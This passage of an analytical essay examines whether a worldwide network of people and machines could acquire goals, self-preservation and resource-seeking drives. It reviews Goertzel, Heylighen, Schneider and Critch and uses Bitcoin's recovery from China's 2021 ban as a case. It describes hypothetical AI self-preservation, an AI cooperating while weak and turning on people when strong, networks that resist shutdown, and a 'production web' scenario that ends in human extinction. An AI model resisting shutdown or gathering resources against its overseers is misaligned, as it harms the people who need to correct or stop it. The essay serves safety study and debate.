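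Goertzel objects to the words "in principle" in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. The laws of thermodynamics, he points out, also allow in principle that a person's head will reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, yet nobody worries about that. He would rather know which goals the minds that people actually build are likely to have. Those minds, he argues, will start as systems that people design and teach, and then change as they interact with the world. He thinks this process is very unlikely to produce a superhuman mind devoted to something as stupid as paperclips.

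The chicken is a poor comparison because nobody is trying to make one, whereas researchers who build agents that learn from experience mostly have them maximise expected reward, according to Goertzel's own later account. A mind devoted to a single score may still be unlikely, but a good deal of engineering is moving in that direction.

### What would a dog predict?

In his 2015 article, Goertzel also explains why he ties the danger to reward maximisers. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make us smile paralyses our faces into permanent smiles. Goertzel sees this as a problem for AI that works from an explicit utility function. A system that learned human values through long contact with people would not depend on the wording of an instruction.

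Goertzel thinks that the prediction of convergent drives reads human and animal traits into machines. He compares it to a dog expecting future super-dogs to care mainly about meat, sex and running around in fields. Evolution produced us as separate individuals who sometimes fight over resources, so survival and power seem to us like what any mind would want. He adds that systems unattached to their own identity might win a competition between AIs. He also complains that Bostrom's thesis is too vague to test, because the "broad spectrum" of agents that Bostrom says would pursue the drives could mean 90 percent of them or 0.01 percent.

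The complaint about vagueness is fair. The dog analogy is less convincing, because Omohundro derived his robot's reasons to survive from its goal, not from any likeness to animals. The dog in the analogy would also be partly right, since super-dogs might have no interest in meat but would still need energy. Goertzel's best reply is that advanced technology will make resources so abundant that nobody has to struggle for them, though he admits that the effect on motives is hard to foresee.

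He then asks of the global brain, "What would be its utility function?" He leaves open whether goals and utility functions are even the right concepts for it. He also considers the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's worry that any mixture of people and machines must either hold its machines back or become almost entirely machine, with people doing perhaps a quadrillionth of the thinking. Goertzel sees some truth in this but answers that humans have not made ants obsolete. That answer is less comforting given his remark elsewhere in the article that ants cannot predict whether people who settle a new continent will destroy their colonies.

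### What a changing mind still needs

Even if Weinbaum, Veitas and Goertzel are right that the global brain will keep revising its goals, it may still need resources at every stage. For example, a woman might want to be a pianist at 20, run a bakery at 30 and sail round the world at 50. Her final goals have changed completely, but she has needed money and good health throughout.

An agent who expects her goals to change has an extra reason to gather resources that serve many purposes. Suppose a pianist can spend her savings on a grand piano, which would be worth 12 to her if she is still a pianist in ten years and 2 if she is a baker. If she keeps the money, it will be worth 9 to her either way. If she is sure she will remain a pianist, she should buy the piano. If she thinks there is an even chance she will become a baker, the piano's expected value is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7, so she should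 keep the money.

The argument for gathering resources works only if an agent cares now about what it will want later. A robot that wants only to win at chess does not. It would resist being turned into a checkers player, and if it knew it could not prevent the change, it would have no reason to save resources for playing checkers. So the argument would not apply to a system that changes its goals and is indifferent to its own future.

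But open-ended intelligence, as Goertzel later describes it, includes survival among its goals. His blog post *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond* defines it roughly as the ability to maintain a system's existence as an individual, and to enable its transformation into something beyond its present self, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources. He gives such systems two core goals. G0 is to maintain individuation and to transcend oneself, and G1 is to enable G0 for all systems. He says that the essence of individuation is survival, so survival is part of G0 and does not have to follow from another goal.

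The 2015 paper supports a similar conclusion. Weinbaum and Veitas say that the process by which agents form is not biased towards preserving any identity, and that it involves falling apart as much as coming together. But once a self-maintaining network has an identity, they write, its persistence becomes "a prime directive" and it tends to resist further change. They soften this by arguing that most real individuals have "fluid" identities. A choir, for example, may replace all its singers over forty years and remain a choir, but throughout that time it still needs singers and somewhere to rehearse.

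Weinbaum says something close to this about humanity. In comments that Goertzel quotes, he compares it to an embryo with an indefinite gestation period. He thinks there is no single answer to what such an embryo should do, apart from "fulfilling the very basic conditions to sustain the continuation of the process".

Goertzel's best defence is that a system may have to give up its own continuity to change radically. It might let itself end so that something better can take its place. This differs from ordinary self-preservation, but the difference may not matter much to anyone who competes with the system for electricity. If each system hands its computers and power supply to a successor, the series holds on to them just as firmly as a single system that preserved itself.

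In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) proposes safeguards that do not depend on knowing a machine's goals. He sees the danger in machine agency that emerges before superintelligence is feasible. He would ban autonomous systems from harvesting energy directly from their environment, and he recommends global energy audits to detect emergent agency. Such an audit might detect a network that had begun to secure its own power supply.

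### Goals that nobody can foresee

Even if an open-ended system had no drives, people would still have to live with whatever goals it developed. Weinbaum and Veitas call the final products of open-ended intelligence "inherently unpredictable", and therefore hard to harness for a useful purpose. In the slides for their Berlin talk, *Open-ended Intelligence* (2015), they say that goal-oriented systems are tools and open-ended ones are not. They also ask whether we can control a general intelligence, and whether we should if we can.

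Goertzel thinks an observer can often work out afterwards which goals such a system was pursuing, but generally cannot predict which ones it will pursue after its next transformation. In the 2015 article he also tends to agree with Bostrom that an AI that starts with human-friendly goals and is free to modify itself will probably end up pursuing others. Self-modification might therefore lead a machine to abandon the goal of making paperclips, but it could also lead a nursing robot to abandon the goal of caring for patients.

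Goertzel's proposed "AGI Nanny" would be an AI that protects humanity from its own dangerous technologies for a while, so that more advanced AI can emerge at a measured pace. If the nanny can revise its goals freely, it may give up this job, but if it cannot, it is the kind of closed system that he expects advanced minds to outgrow.

Weinbaum and Veitas's most significant example of open-ended intelligence, natural evolution, isn't reassuring either. It has no goal, and it produced tigers, tapeworms and humans. Goertzel calls it "extremely cruel and wasteful" by his own ethical standards, and he hopes that future intelligence will develop with evolution's openness but without its methods. That hope may be reasonable, but openness can't be the basis for it, because evolution is open-ended too.

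He also concedes that a system that absorbs its values from people could learn the wrong lessons, or could cooperate while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong. He cannot rule out that advanced AI will be indifferent to humans, and he writes that "there are no guarantees, there never have been any guarantees." He admits that he has no proof for his intuition that pursuing advanced AI will do more good than harm.

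### The defenders' answers

Goertzel replies to the paperclip example that an open-ended intelligence would never pursue such a goal, because covering the universe with paperclips would destroy the system itself. He accepts that a paperclip maximiser might be possible, but would classify it as a runaway physical process, like an atom bomb, and not as a form of general intelligence. Classifying it this way would not make it less dangerous to people.

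G1 would help people more, since a system that wanted everyone to survive and grow would have a reason to leave them room. But Goertzel doesn't show that an open-ended system has to adopt G1. He says that if the universe tends towards the growth of such systems, that tendency would work like an immune system against paperclip maximisers. G1 is also hard to apply, because a system that took "all systems" literally would have to weigh a person's interests against those of a tapeworm inside them.

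Goertzel also proposes a standard for cooperation, which he hopes the global brain will come to meet. A group is cooperative if each agent tries to keep it on the Pareto frontier, where nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off, and the group as a whole counts as one of the parties. This rules out waste but permits extreme inequality. If people and a network of machines divide ten units of energy, and each side always benefits from more, then giving all ten to the machines is on the frontier, because any other division would leave the machines worse off. Goertzel also mentions that a society of fairly independent agents might fuse, in an open-ended way, into something like the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs individuals.

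His most practical answer is that how people raise an AI will matter more than its initial goals, which he regards as scaffolding. He expects good results if many people take part in its development and the system is cooperative from the start. He founded SingularityNET, a decentralised network for AI, partly for this reason. He worries about an AI economy whose main uses are "selling, killing, spying and gambling". On this view, the safety of the global brain depends much more on what its members use AI for than on whether it has a utility function.

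Goertzel's view has changed little since 2015, when he thought that nobody should aim for an AI that provably keeps its first goals for ever. In May 2024 he published a post in the same vein, "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". In October 2025 he replied to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. In the reply, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he accepts that nobody can be certain that AI won't lead to human extinction. He calls the leap from there to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination", in a passage that Clark (2025) quotes in a mailing-list message, *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*. His argument is a good reply to people who are certain of disaster, but it gives no independent reason to expect safety.

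Recent technical papers explore designs between fixed goals and unlimited change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) considers goals about goals that would make a self-modifying system keep its aims or change them only moderately. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes MetaMo, a framework that places two "overgoals" above an agent's ordinary goals. Transcendence favours exploration and revision, and individuation favours self-preservation and continuity. A stability condition prevents small disturbances from growing into large changes of behaviour within a few cycles. For example, it rules out a disturbance of 0.01 doubling every cycle, which would exceed 10 after ten cycles.

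In a chatbot, this self-preservation is fairly harmless. It covers keeping a coherent identity, avoiding destabilising changes and respecting safety limits. The designers included it deliberately to balance open-endedness, because a system that is free to become anything may not stay safe for long. In a network that managed its own servers and power supply, the same overgoal could also give it a reason to keep them.

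## Self-maintenance in systems with no controller

The MetaMo framework includes a tendency towards self-preservation by design. A bacterium has one too, although nobody designed it and it isn't aware that it exists. If a network of people and machines can acquire such a tendency in a similar way, it could maintain itself and recover from attempts to change it without a utility function, a plan or anyone in charge.

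### Returning to a state

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces a short essay that became central to cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), back to this work. The essay proposes to study an object only through what it does to its surroundings and how that depends on what they do to it. It calls behaviour "teleological" only if it is controlled by the difference between the object's present state and the state it is heading for. A torpedo that steers by a ship's noise meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, however useful it is, because it isn't heading for any final state.

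Goal-like dynamics are a generalisation of this idea. A system has them if it tends to reach certain states, and to return to them after a disturbance by counteracting it, though no part of the system holds those states as a goal. Take a quantity that a system keeps at 10, correcting half of the remaining error at each step:

next value = value + 0.5 × (10 − value)

If a shock knocks the value down to 4, the error is 6, so the next value is 7. The values after that are 8.5 and 9.25, and after ten steps the value is within 0.01 of 10.

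A system can return to 10 without any part of it representing that number. A pond that gains 5 units of water at each step and loses half of what it holds follows the same sequence. From 4 it goes to 4 + 5 − 2 = 7, then to 8.5 and 9.25, approaching 10.

We can learn more from a lasting disturbance than from a single shock. If a farmer draws off 1 unit at each step, the pond settles at 8, where it loses 4, the farmer takes 1 and the inflow replaces all 5. By contrast, if someone opens a window in a house with good heating, the boiler burns more gas until the rooms are back near 21 degrees. In his 2007 paper on the global superorganism, Heylighen follows the control theorist William Powers in treating this kind of correction as the mark of effective control. Small deviations set off large corrections, so the outcome depends much more on the system than on the disturbance.

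Recovery also has limits. A stock of fish may grow back after one bad year but die out if boats take so many that the survivors rarely find a mate.

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, expresses these ideas in terms of dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves into from many starting points and doesn't leave by itself. He interprets a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium, meaning one that takes a steady flow of energy to maintain. A goal in this sense requires no designer, conscious intention or cause in the future. He argues that this interpretation also explains the signs earlier writers tried to use to recognise goals, such as reaching the same end from different starting points, or by different means when the usual ones fail.

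### Ball, thermostat, bacterium, planner

Very different systems can return to a state after a disturbance. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom if someone pushes it, and needs no energy to stay there. A thermostat and its boiler need a continuing supply of fuel to hold a room at its set temperature. But they don't make their own parts, and the thermostat doesn't respond to someone reaching to unplug it, because it measures only temperature.

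A bacterium builds its own parts from what it takes in, and once it stops, nothing is left to correct the failure. It has many inherited responses, such as swimming away from a poison, but it doesn't compare possible futures. A planner does, so it can act against a disturbance that hasn't happened yet, as Omohundro's chess robot does when it expects its engineer to unplug it. Rosenblueth and his co-authors had already singled out prediction, observing that a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

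| System | Needs a steady flow of energy to hold its state | Makes its own parts | Compares forecasts of what its actions would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | No | No |
| Thermostat and boiler | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess robot | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

The Brussels group has not always kept these cases apart. Heylighen and Beigi's *Mind outside Brain* (2018), which credits even a catalyst with desires, describes a ball on a hillside as wanting to be at the bottom. It argues that physicists can restate causal laws as laws under which some quantity takes its best value, so that a falling stone can be said to minimise its potential energy. It adds that no formal criterion separates the systems we should describe as having desires from those we shouldn't, and so it extends the description to all of them.

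On this view, a global brain has something like a utility function, but a falling stone does too, so we can't use this description to judge whether a system is dangerous. Heylighen's later definition is more useful because it excludes the ball at rest and covers only systems that must work to stay as they are.

### Networks that rebuild their own parts

Unlike the thermostat, the bacterium has processes that keep producing the parts that carry them out. This is usually called autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production". In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) look for a way it could begin among chemicals. Earlier theories started from sets of molecules that speed up one another's production, but these sets tend to be too unstable and too dependent on their environment.

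The 2021 paper uses a theory in which a network of reactions counts as an "organisation" when it is both closed and self-maintaining. It is closed if its reactions produce only kinds of things it already contains, and self-maintaining if it replaces everything at least as fast as it uses it up. Heylighen and Beigi give the example of a very simplified model of life on Earth, in which plants turn minerals and carbon dioxide into more plants and oxygen, animals eat the plants, everything that dies becomes waste, and bacteria turn the waste back into minerals and carbon dioxide.

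A "reaction" can be any process that turns some things into others, so the theory also covers markets and cities. Suppose a town has 1,000 taxis, of which 20 break down beyond repair every month. Each taxi pays €200 a month into a shared fund, which automatically buys replacements at €8,000 each. The fund takes in €200,000 a month and needs only €160,000, so the fleet maintains itself and the surplus buys five extra taxis. If the price rises to €20,000, the fund can replace only ten of the 20. The fleet then shrinks by 1 percent a month, and it never recovers because the fund's income shrinks at the same rate. Whether the fleet survives depends on the rates of breakdown and replacement, even if the drivers care only about their own wages.

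The fleet can last for decades even if none of its original taxis or drivers is left after ten years. Heylighen and Beigi allow for this by requiring an organisation to reconstitute only its "essential" components, and they admit there is a lot of leeway in deciding which those are. This matters for people inside a global brain, because a network can be excellent at maintaining itself while replacing any particular member, much as a body sheds skin cells.

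Heylighen and Beigi apply the theory to social systems and conclude that self-production, which they equate with survival and growth, is an "implicit goal" of these systems. They say an organisation's course of action moves towards an attractor that defines its "collective desire". One of their examples is an office coffee room, which they say embodies the organisation's implicit desire for its staff to meet. This example is weak because a pleasant room attracts people whether or not anything corrects a disturbance. If management closed the room and staff soon began meeting around a kettle on somebody's desk, that would be better evidence that the office returns to a particular state.

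CLEA, a research centre at Heylighen's university, has a project on how goal-directedness began. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness* calls survival, or self-maintenance, "the primary, universal goal" and attributes goals to organisms, social systems and thermostats. This overstates the case, since a thermostat does nothing for its own survival. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)* says that a successful model would suggest that goal-directedness tends to organise itself out of any sufficiently rich set of interactions, including social ones. This is a hoped-for result, but if the project confirms it, a worldwide network of people and machines would be an obvious place to expect goals, and the group's own research would count against the safety argument.

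### Society as a superorganism

Heylighen applies the same reasoning to the whole world in *The Global Superorganism*. People produce more people with the help of machines, and machines produce more machines with the help of people, so society constantly rebuilds itself. Countries, companies and families depend on goods and knowledge from outside, so in his view only global society is closed enough to count as autopoietic.

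He then describes its organs. Mines and oil wells correspond to eating, refineries to digestion, and roads, railways and pipelines to blood vessels. The police, the courts and the army form an immune system, which controls outside invaders and also insiders who break the rules, as a body controls cancer cells. Reporters and scientists serve as senses, while governments, markets and voters make decisions.

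His example of control without a controller is the market. When a product becomes scarce, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the price falls again. Nobody is in control, yet after a bad harvest or a strike, supply returns to the level set by consumer demand. This is reassuring, but according to the same paper, all of an organism's goals are subordinate to the survival and reproduction of its organisation. Meeting demand and preserving the network lead to the same result as long as people want what keeps the network running, but to different results when people want less of it.

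Heylighen discusses countries that refuse to join the emerging global society. A country that leaves loses products, technology and information, so it falls further behind, and its backwardness puts pressure on the regime to change course. He cites Albania before the fall of communism as an example. This pressure acts as a restoring force on the network, because it brings the country back without anyone having to retrieve it. Heylighen thinks that probably only a major catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, could stop the development of this global society. He means this as good news, but a system that is so hard to stop is also hard for its members to correct.

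He takes seriously the objection that a superorganism sounds totalitarian. He replies that mutual dependence makes it harder for any one organisation or dictator to dominate the others. He also appeals to the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller must be at least as complex as whatever it controls. No centre could direct billions of people in detail, so to maximise "its own control over its environment and its chances for survival", the superorganism should leave them as free as possible. This is a good reply to the fear of a new Stalin, but it is weaker as a promise of freedom, because it makes people's freedom a means to the survival of the whole. If obedient members ever served that survival better, the same argument would favour obedience.

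Heylighen concedes that nobody can do experiments on global society, so we have to wait and see whether it works like this. In 2007 he expected most of the developments he predicted to happen within 10 to 20 years. One was an automated distribution network, perhaps of tunnels, connecting warehouses to people's homes, but most parcels still arrive by van.

The theory also has a gap, which comes up in *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), a conversation between Heylighen and the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson. Wilson asks how agents that each follow their own adaptive strategies form a system that is adaptive as a whole. Heylighen answers that the agents needn't be adaptive at all, because the adaptive system is all of them adjusting to one another. But mutual adjustment doesn't guarantee that the whole defends any state, let alone a good one. For example, every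 driver in a traffic jam adjusts to the car in front, but those adjustments don't keep traffic flowing.

In the same conversation, Heylighen himself warns against reading too much into such simulations. He says researchers often adjust the rules until the result looks right and then claim to have proved something about the world.

Marta Lenartowicz, lead author of *The Human Takeover*, had argued in her 2017 article *Creatures of the Semiosphere* that the picture of a superintelligence made of humans and technology leaves out a third party, social systems. She treats these systems as having interests of their own. She draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a social system consists of communications, not people.

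A government ministry, for example, may keep the same forms and procedures for forty years even though all its staff have changed. That could be inertia. But if a minister abolishes a form and an equivalent one appears within a year, though nobody set out to restore it, something is counteracting the disturbance. If Lenartowicz is right, the global brain will connect many systems that have long maintained themselves, rather than start as a neutral network that might later develop aims.

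### Do global brains evolve goals?

Schneider, who expects global brains to "evolve goals", makes the most direct claim that networks will become agents. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI will keep getting smarter until there are "hyperintelligent" systems, either lopsided savants or full superintelligences.
2. At least one of them will be a global brain, with an integrated, worldwide presence on the internet that includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
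3. People will become nodes that both send information to it and receive feedback from it.
4. If all this happens, these people will be part of a global brain.

She concludes that people who are "wired in" will belong to a global brain, and thinks many of us already act as nodes when we use social media.

So the conclusion is about membership, and goals appear in the definition of a global brain. Schneider defines a global brain as a system that frames goals and pursues them autonomously, is "leashed in" (controlled by an organisation), or is partly both. Someone could accept all four premises and still think that every global brain will be leashed in.

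She does explain why the services would join up. Companies profit from connecting their products, and drivers like a car that works with their phone. She also describes how a company's system can develop instrumental goals, such as making it difficult for customers to leave. Gmail, for example, makes it awkward to attach a file that isn't already in Google's cloud. But Google has managers who want customers to stay, so the example doesn't show a goal arising without a controller.

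She mostly appeals to weak emergence to explain how a system could escape control. In weak emergence, facts about a whole are unexpected given the principles that govern its parts. This is a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't explain why a system would surprise us by having a goal. A traffic jam has no goals, but it can still surprise someone who knows everything about engines and brakes.

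She comes closer to a mechanism with "dissolvence", the loss of freedom that parts suffer when they form a whole. Cells in a body can do less on their own than free-living cells, and the body processes information more efficiently as a result. She suggests that repeated cycles of emergence and dissolvence in a global brain might lead to increasingly efficient processing, perhaps as an underlying tendency that nobody planned. But greater efficiency isn't a goal, and she doesn't show how it would lead to one.

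Her experimental example is a hide-and-seek game in which OpenAI's AI teams collected objects to gain an advantage. OpenAI trained the teams by rewarding them for winning, so the game shows agents finding unexpected ways to reach a goal they were given, not a network acquiring a goal. Her claim that an AI pursuing its goals can develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources also starts from an AI that already has goals.

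Schneider acknowledges part of this gap. She writes that market forces, the cost of computing and regulation shape global brains, rather than Darwinian evolution, and that we lack a theory for this kind of evolution. Heylighen's account of self-maintenance could fill some of the gap, since it explains how a network could come to maintain a state without anybody choosing it. Competition between networks might also help fill it.

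Her worry about products from rival firms, which she calls the "megasystem control problem", is more convincing because it doesn't depend on goals. No company or government has the authority or the capacity to control what the products do together. She compares testing one chatbot at a time to studying a single bird to explain a flock.

She also describes a "network identification problem". One app may belong to several networks, some of them secret, so even specialists may not be able to tell where a system begins and ends. If such a network did harm, nobody would know what to switch off, whether or not it was trying to stay on.

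### Is self-maintenance a drive?

A defender of the safety argument can reasonably reply that Bostrom's agents arrive at their drives by reasoning. A system that merely returns to a state doesn't reason, so its self-maintenance is not yet a convergent drive, however similar the two may look from outside.

A heating system set to 21 degrees stops burning extra gas once it reaches that temperature, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maximiser can always use more resources. A system that only corrects errors doesn't act until an error occurs, and it copes mainly with disturbances for which it already has a response. Internet routers redirect traffic when a cable breaks, but they do nothing about a law that will close a data centre next year.

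Still, a network may be hard to shut down even if no part of it foresees the shutdown or knows that anyone is attempting it. Suppose officials disconnect 10 nodes a day from a network of 1,000, while the remaining nodes restore half of the missing ones each day. The number of missing nodes settles at 20, because at that point the network restores 10 a day. To keep half of the network down, the officials would have to disconnect 250 nodes every day. They might do better to disconnect nearly all the nodes at once, leaving too few to do the repairs, as with the overfished stock.

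Self-maintenance would be a drive in Bostrom's sense only if the system had the chess robot's foresight, which would let it build up reserves against a shutdown it expects or find a new method when the old one fails. The state it defends would also have to include its own continued operation, not just a quantity such as temperature or price.

Organisms suggest how such a state could come to guide the choice of means. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as temporary attractors in an organism's activity, linked as means and ends to the organism's self-maintenance. Reaching for a glass, for example, serves drinking, which serves staying alive. In their account, the norms come from self-maintenance, without a utility function. But they are writing about organisms that sense and move, and whether a network could develop the same structure is an open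 question.

A network could also get its foresight from members who are only protecting their own interests. For example, a firm that sells advertising on a social network can see a hostile law coming and pay lobbyists to stop it. The firm does this to protect its income, but it also helps protect the network from a threat that the network's routers could never detect.

Heylighen's superorganism would have foresight. He wants the network to automate the "decider", which works out a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to the goal, and he writes that in more advanced control systems, actions may anticipate situations in a distant and uncertain future. A planner whose goal is to satisfy public demand can't do so after somebody has dismantled it, so it has the same reason to survive as the robot that wants to play chess, even though Heylighen would say that taking its goal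 from the public makes it harmless. Anyone who accepts the superorganism model in full therefore can't defend a global brain by saying that it merely maintains itself.

### Tests of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a formal test that could help settle such questions. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a mouse usually goes left to reach some cheese. If we rearrange the floor so that a mouse setting off left nearly always slides right, a mouse that wants the cheese will learn to set off right. The paper represents such changes in a causal diagram and gives a procedure for finding the agents in a system from experiments on it.

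A finished thermostat fails this test. If an electrician swaps two wires so that the "heat" signal turns on the air conditioning, the thermostat will keep sending that signal as the house gets colder. The engineer who designed it would pass, because she would have wired it differently if she had known about the swap. Whether a system counts as an agent can therefore depend on whether we include the process that made it.

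In Heylighen's model of challenge propagation, whether the network adapts depends on which effects we change. It adapts to changes in how much its users benefit. If a repair forum starts giving bad advice, for example, the café owners who use it stop benefiting, their links to it weaken, and their questions go elsewhere.

Suppose heavy traffic begins to overload the power grid that the network runs on. Links would weaken once blackouts made them useless, but a link that caused much of the overload would weaken no faster than one that caused none. So the model adapts to a threat to its survival only after the damage is done, and its response doesn't depend on the cause. This supports the defenders, at least for the model as Heylighen has published it. The real internet also has engineers who would notice the overload and act.

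*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, perhaps imperfectly, than by assuming that it acts at random. Suppose a social network repeatedly chooses between two posts, one of which will keep the reader online for longer. If it always picks that post, the goal of keeping people online earns the maximum score of 1 bit per choice. If it picks that post three times out of four, the score is

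0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits

and if it picks each post half the time, the score is zero.

The two tests can give different results. The thermostat fails the first but does well on the second, because the goal of keeping the room at 21 degrees predicts its behaviour almost perfectly. A network that had always recovered from faults would also score highly on the second test for the goal of staying in operation, but we still wouldn't know how it would respond to a new kind of threat. The first test is more informative for the safety argument, since the worry is about systems that find new ways round obstacles.

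A later study, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025), tests single AI models. It measures a model's abilities on the parts of a task, then checks whether the model fully uses them on the whole task. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities.

All three methods require someone to decide what counts as the system, which for a global brain raises Schneider's identification problem again. Kenton's test also requires experiments, and nobody can rerun the same year with one service connected differently. Researchers would have to rely on accidents, such as the failure of a large cloud provider. They could record which services come back, by what route, and whether the engineers who restored them were following anyone's plan for the whole system.

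## Growth and resource capture through competition

Competition among the parts of a network can make the whole expand, even if no part plans the expansion. Defenders of the safety argument therefore can't assume that a global brain would look after itself and otherwise leave the world alone, even though self-maintenance alone doesn't make a system grow.

### Growth without foresight

Selection is the spread of whatever persists and grows faster than its rivals. Persistence is the simpler of the two. Imagine 1,000 programs running on the internet, half of which restart automatically after a crash while the others stay down. If a tenth of them crash each month, all 500 that restart will still be running after two years, but only about 40 of the others will. More than nine in ten of the remaining programs will then be ones that restart, without any program having predicted a crash or anyone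 having chosen which programs to keep.

Growth works the same way. Two delivery networks start equal in size, and each earns a surplus of 10 percent per cycle. The first puts all its surplus into expansion and grows by 10 percent a cycle. The second spends half on sick pay for its riders and grows by 5 percent. After 50 cycles, the first is 1.10⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times its original size and the second is 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5 times, so the first holds 117 / (117 + 11.5), or about 91 percent, of their combined size.

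Neither network changed its policy, yet the delivery business as a whole looks as if it had learned something. Its average growth rate, weighted by size, has risen from 7.5 to about 9.6 percent, and the share of the business that provides sick pay has fallen from half to 9 percent. The geneticist George Price found a general equation for such changes. If every network keeps its own trait, it reduces to

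change in average trait = covariance of trait and growth factor / average growth factor

In the first cycle the covariance is 0.000625 and the average growth factor is 1.075, so the average growth rate rises from 7.5 to about 7.56 percent. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that Price's equation does not refer to genes or biology.

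The second network still grew more than elevenfold, so its riders have no reason to complain unless the two networks compete for something scarce, such as customers or electricity. The effect also depends heavily on the size of the growth gap. If sick pay lowered growth only from 10 to 9.9 percent, the generous network would still hold 49 percent of the total after 50 cycles.

Selection threatens the safety argument more than the reasoning about the chess robot does, because selection needs no utility function. Philosopher Maarten Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, while the case for convergent drives rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

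### Electricity for Bitcoin

Bitcoin, a digital currency that began in 2009, is a real network of this kind. No bank or company runs it. Computers around the world keep a shared record of payments, and roughly every ten minutes one of them adds a new batch, called a block, and earns new bitcoins plus fees. To win the right to add a block, a computer has to find a number that passes a certain test, which it can only do by guessing. Miners, the people who run these computers, each have a chance of winning proportional to their share of the network's computing power.

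Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software checks how long those blocks took and makes the test harder or easier to bring the average back to ten minutes a block. Adding machines therefore doesn't produce more bitcoins. The reward is 3.125 bitcoins a block, or about 450 a day.

This rule leads miners to use more electricity. At €80,000 per bitcoin, the daily reward is worth €36 million. If electricity costs €60 per megawatt-hour, that would pay for a ceiling of about 219 terawatt-hours a year. As long as miners together spend much less than the reward, somebody can make money by adding another machine. Actual consumption stays below the ceiling because miners also have to pay for machines and buildings. More efficient machines don't lower the ceiling. A miner who buys them wins a bigger share, the others follow, and the software makes the test harder until costs are close to the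 reward again. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in April 2025 that Bitcoin used about 138 terawatt-hours a year, around half a percent of the world's electricity.

In May and June 2021, China told its Bitcoin miners to shut down. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country had 46 percent of the network's computing power that April. Total computing power fell from about 180 quintillion guesses a second in mid-May to roughly half that by early July. Blocks arrived late until the software had lowered the difficulty of mining several times, including by 28 percent on 3 July.

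Before this, a miner in Texas with 1 percent of the computing power would have won about 9 of the 900 bitcoins that the network paid out each day. With half the competition gone and the difficulty adjusted, the same machines would have made up 2 percent of the total and won about 18. Miners like this one had good reason to buy more machines, and Chinese owners were selling theirs or shipping them abroad. By December the network's computing power had regained its earlier peak. In early 2022, according to the Cambridge centre's figures, about a fifth of it was back in China, where miners were apparently operating in secret.

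Is this power-seeking? Every kilowatt-hour is there because some miner wanted money, so in one sense the network's consumption is only the sum of its miners' aims. Those aims don't explain the recovery very well, though. The Texan miner wasn't trying to repair Bitcoin, and the network would have recovered much the same way if the new machines had gone to Norway. The reward rule explains more than any fact about particular miners. (Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, intended mining to be costly, because anyone who wants to falsify the record then has to outspend the honest miners.)

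Still, "power-seeking" seems the wrong term for Bitcoin's growth. If the price of bitcoin halves, many miners switch off, and nothing in the network acts to stop them. More electricity doesn't let the network do anything new, only guess faster. Bitcoin shows that a leaderless network can take in resources on the scale of a medium-sized country and replace what a government takes away, but not that such a network uses resources to get what it wants, although miners who lobby for cheap electricity certainly do.

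### Processes that outlast their participants

The AI researcher Andrew Critch generalised this pattern in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He starts with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look at something, the others keep going and she catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because it doesn't matter who walks in front. Critch adds that it may be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to keep one person away. Bitcoin in 2021 was also robust and agent-agnostic.

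His main story is about a "production web". Software companies sell a tool that makes business decisions faster than managers can. Firms that use it outcompete the others, which then have to adopt it too. Soon the automated firms trade mostly with one another, too quickly for regulators to keep track. People get plenty of cheap goods, so there is no obvious harm to take to court. Eventually the firms no longer need people, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

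He then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate and keep pace, but the ending is the same. All the versions share competitive pressure, which he describes as a control loop that favours faster producers and eliminates slower ones, including humans. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, adds in a comment (as tkgilbert) that market structure, such as whether there are monopolies or unions, explains more in these cases than any particular firm's actions.

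Critch does not call such processes agents, because he thinks the label would confuse more than it would help. So the story is compatible with all four steps of the safety argument, even though everybody in it dies. The production web has no central utility function, and nothing in it needs to have a drive to survive in Bostrom's sense.

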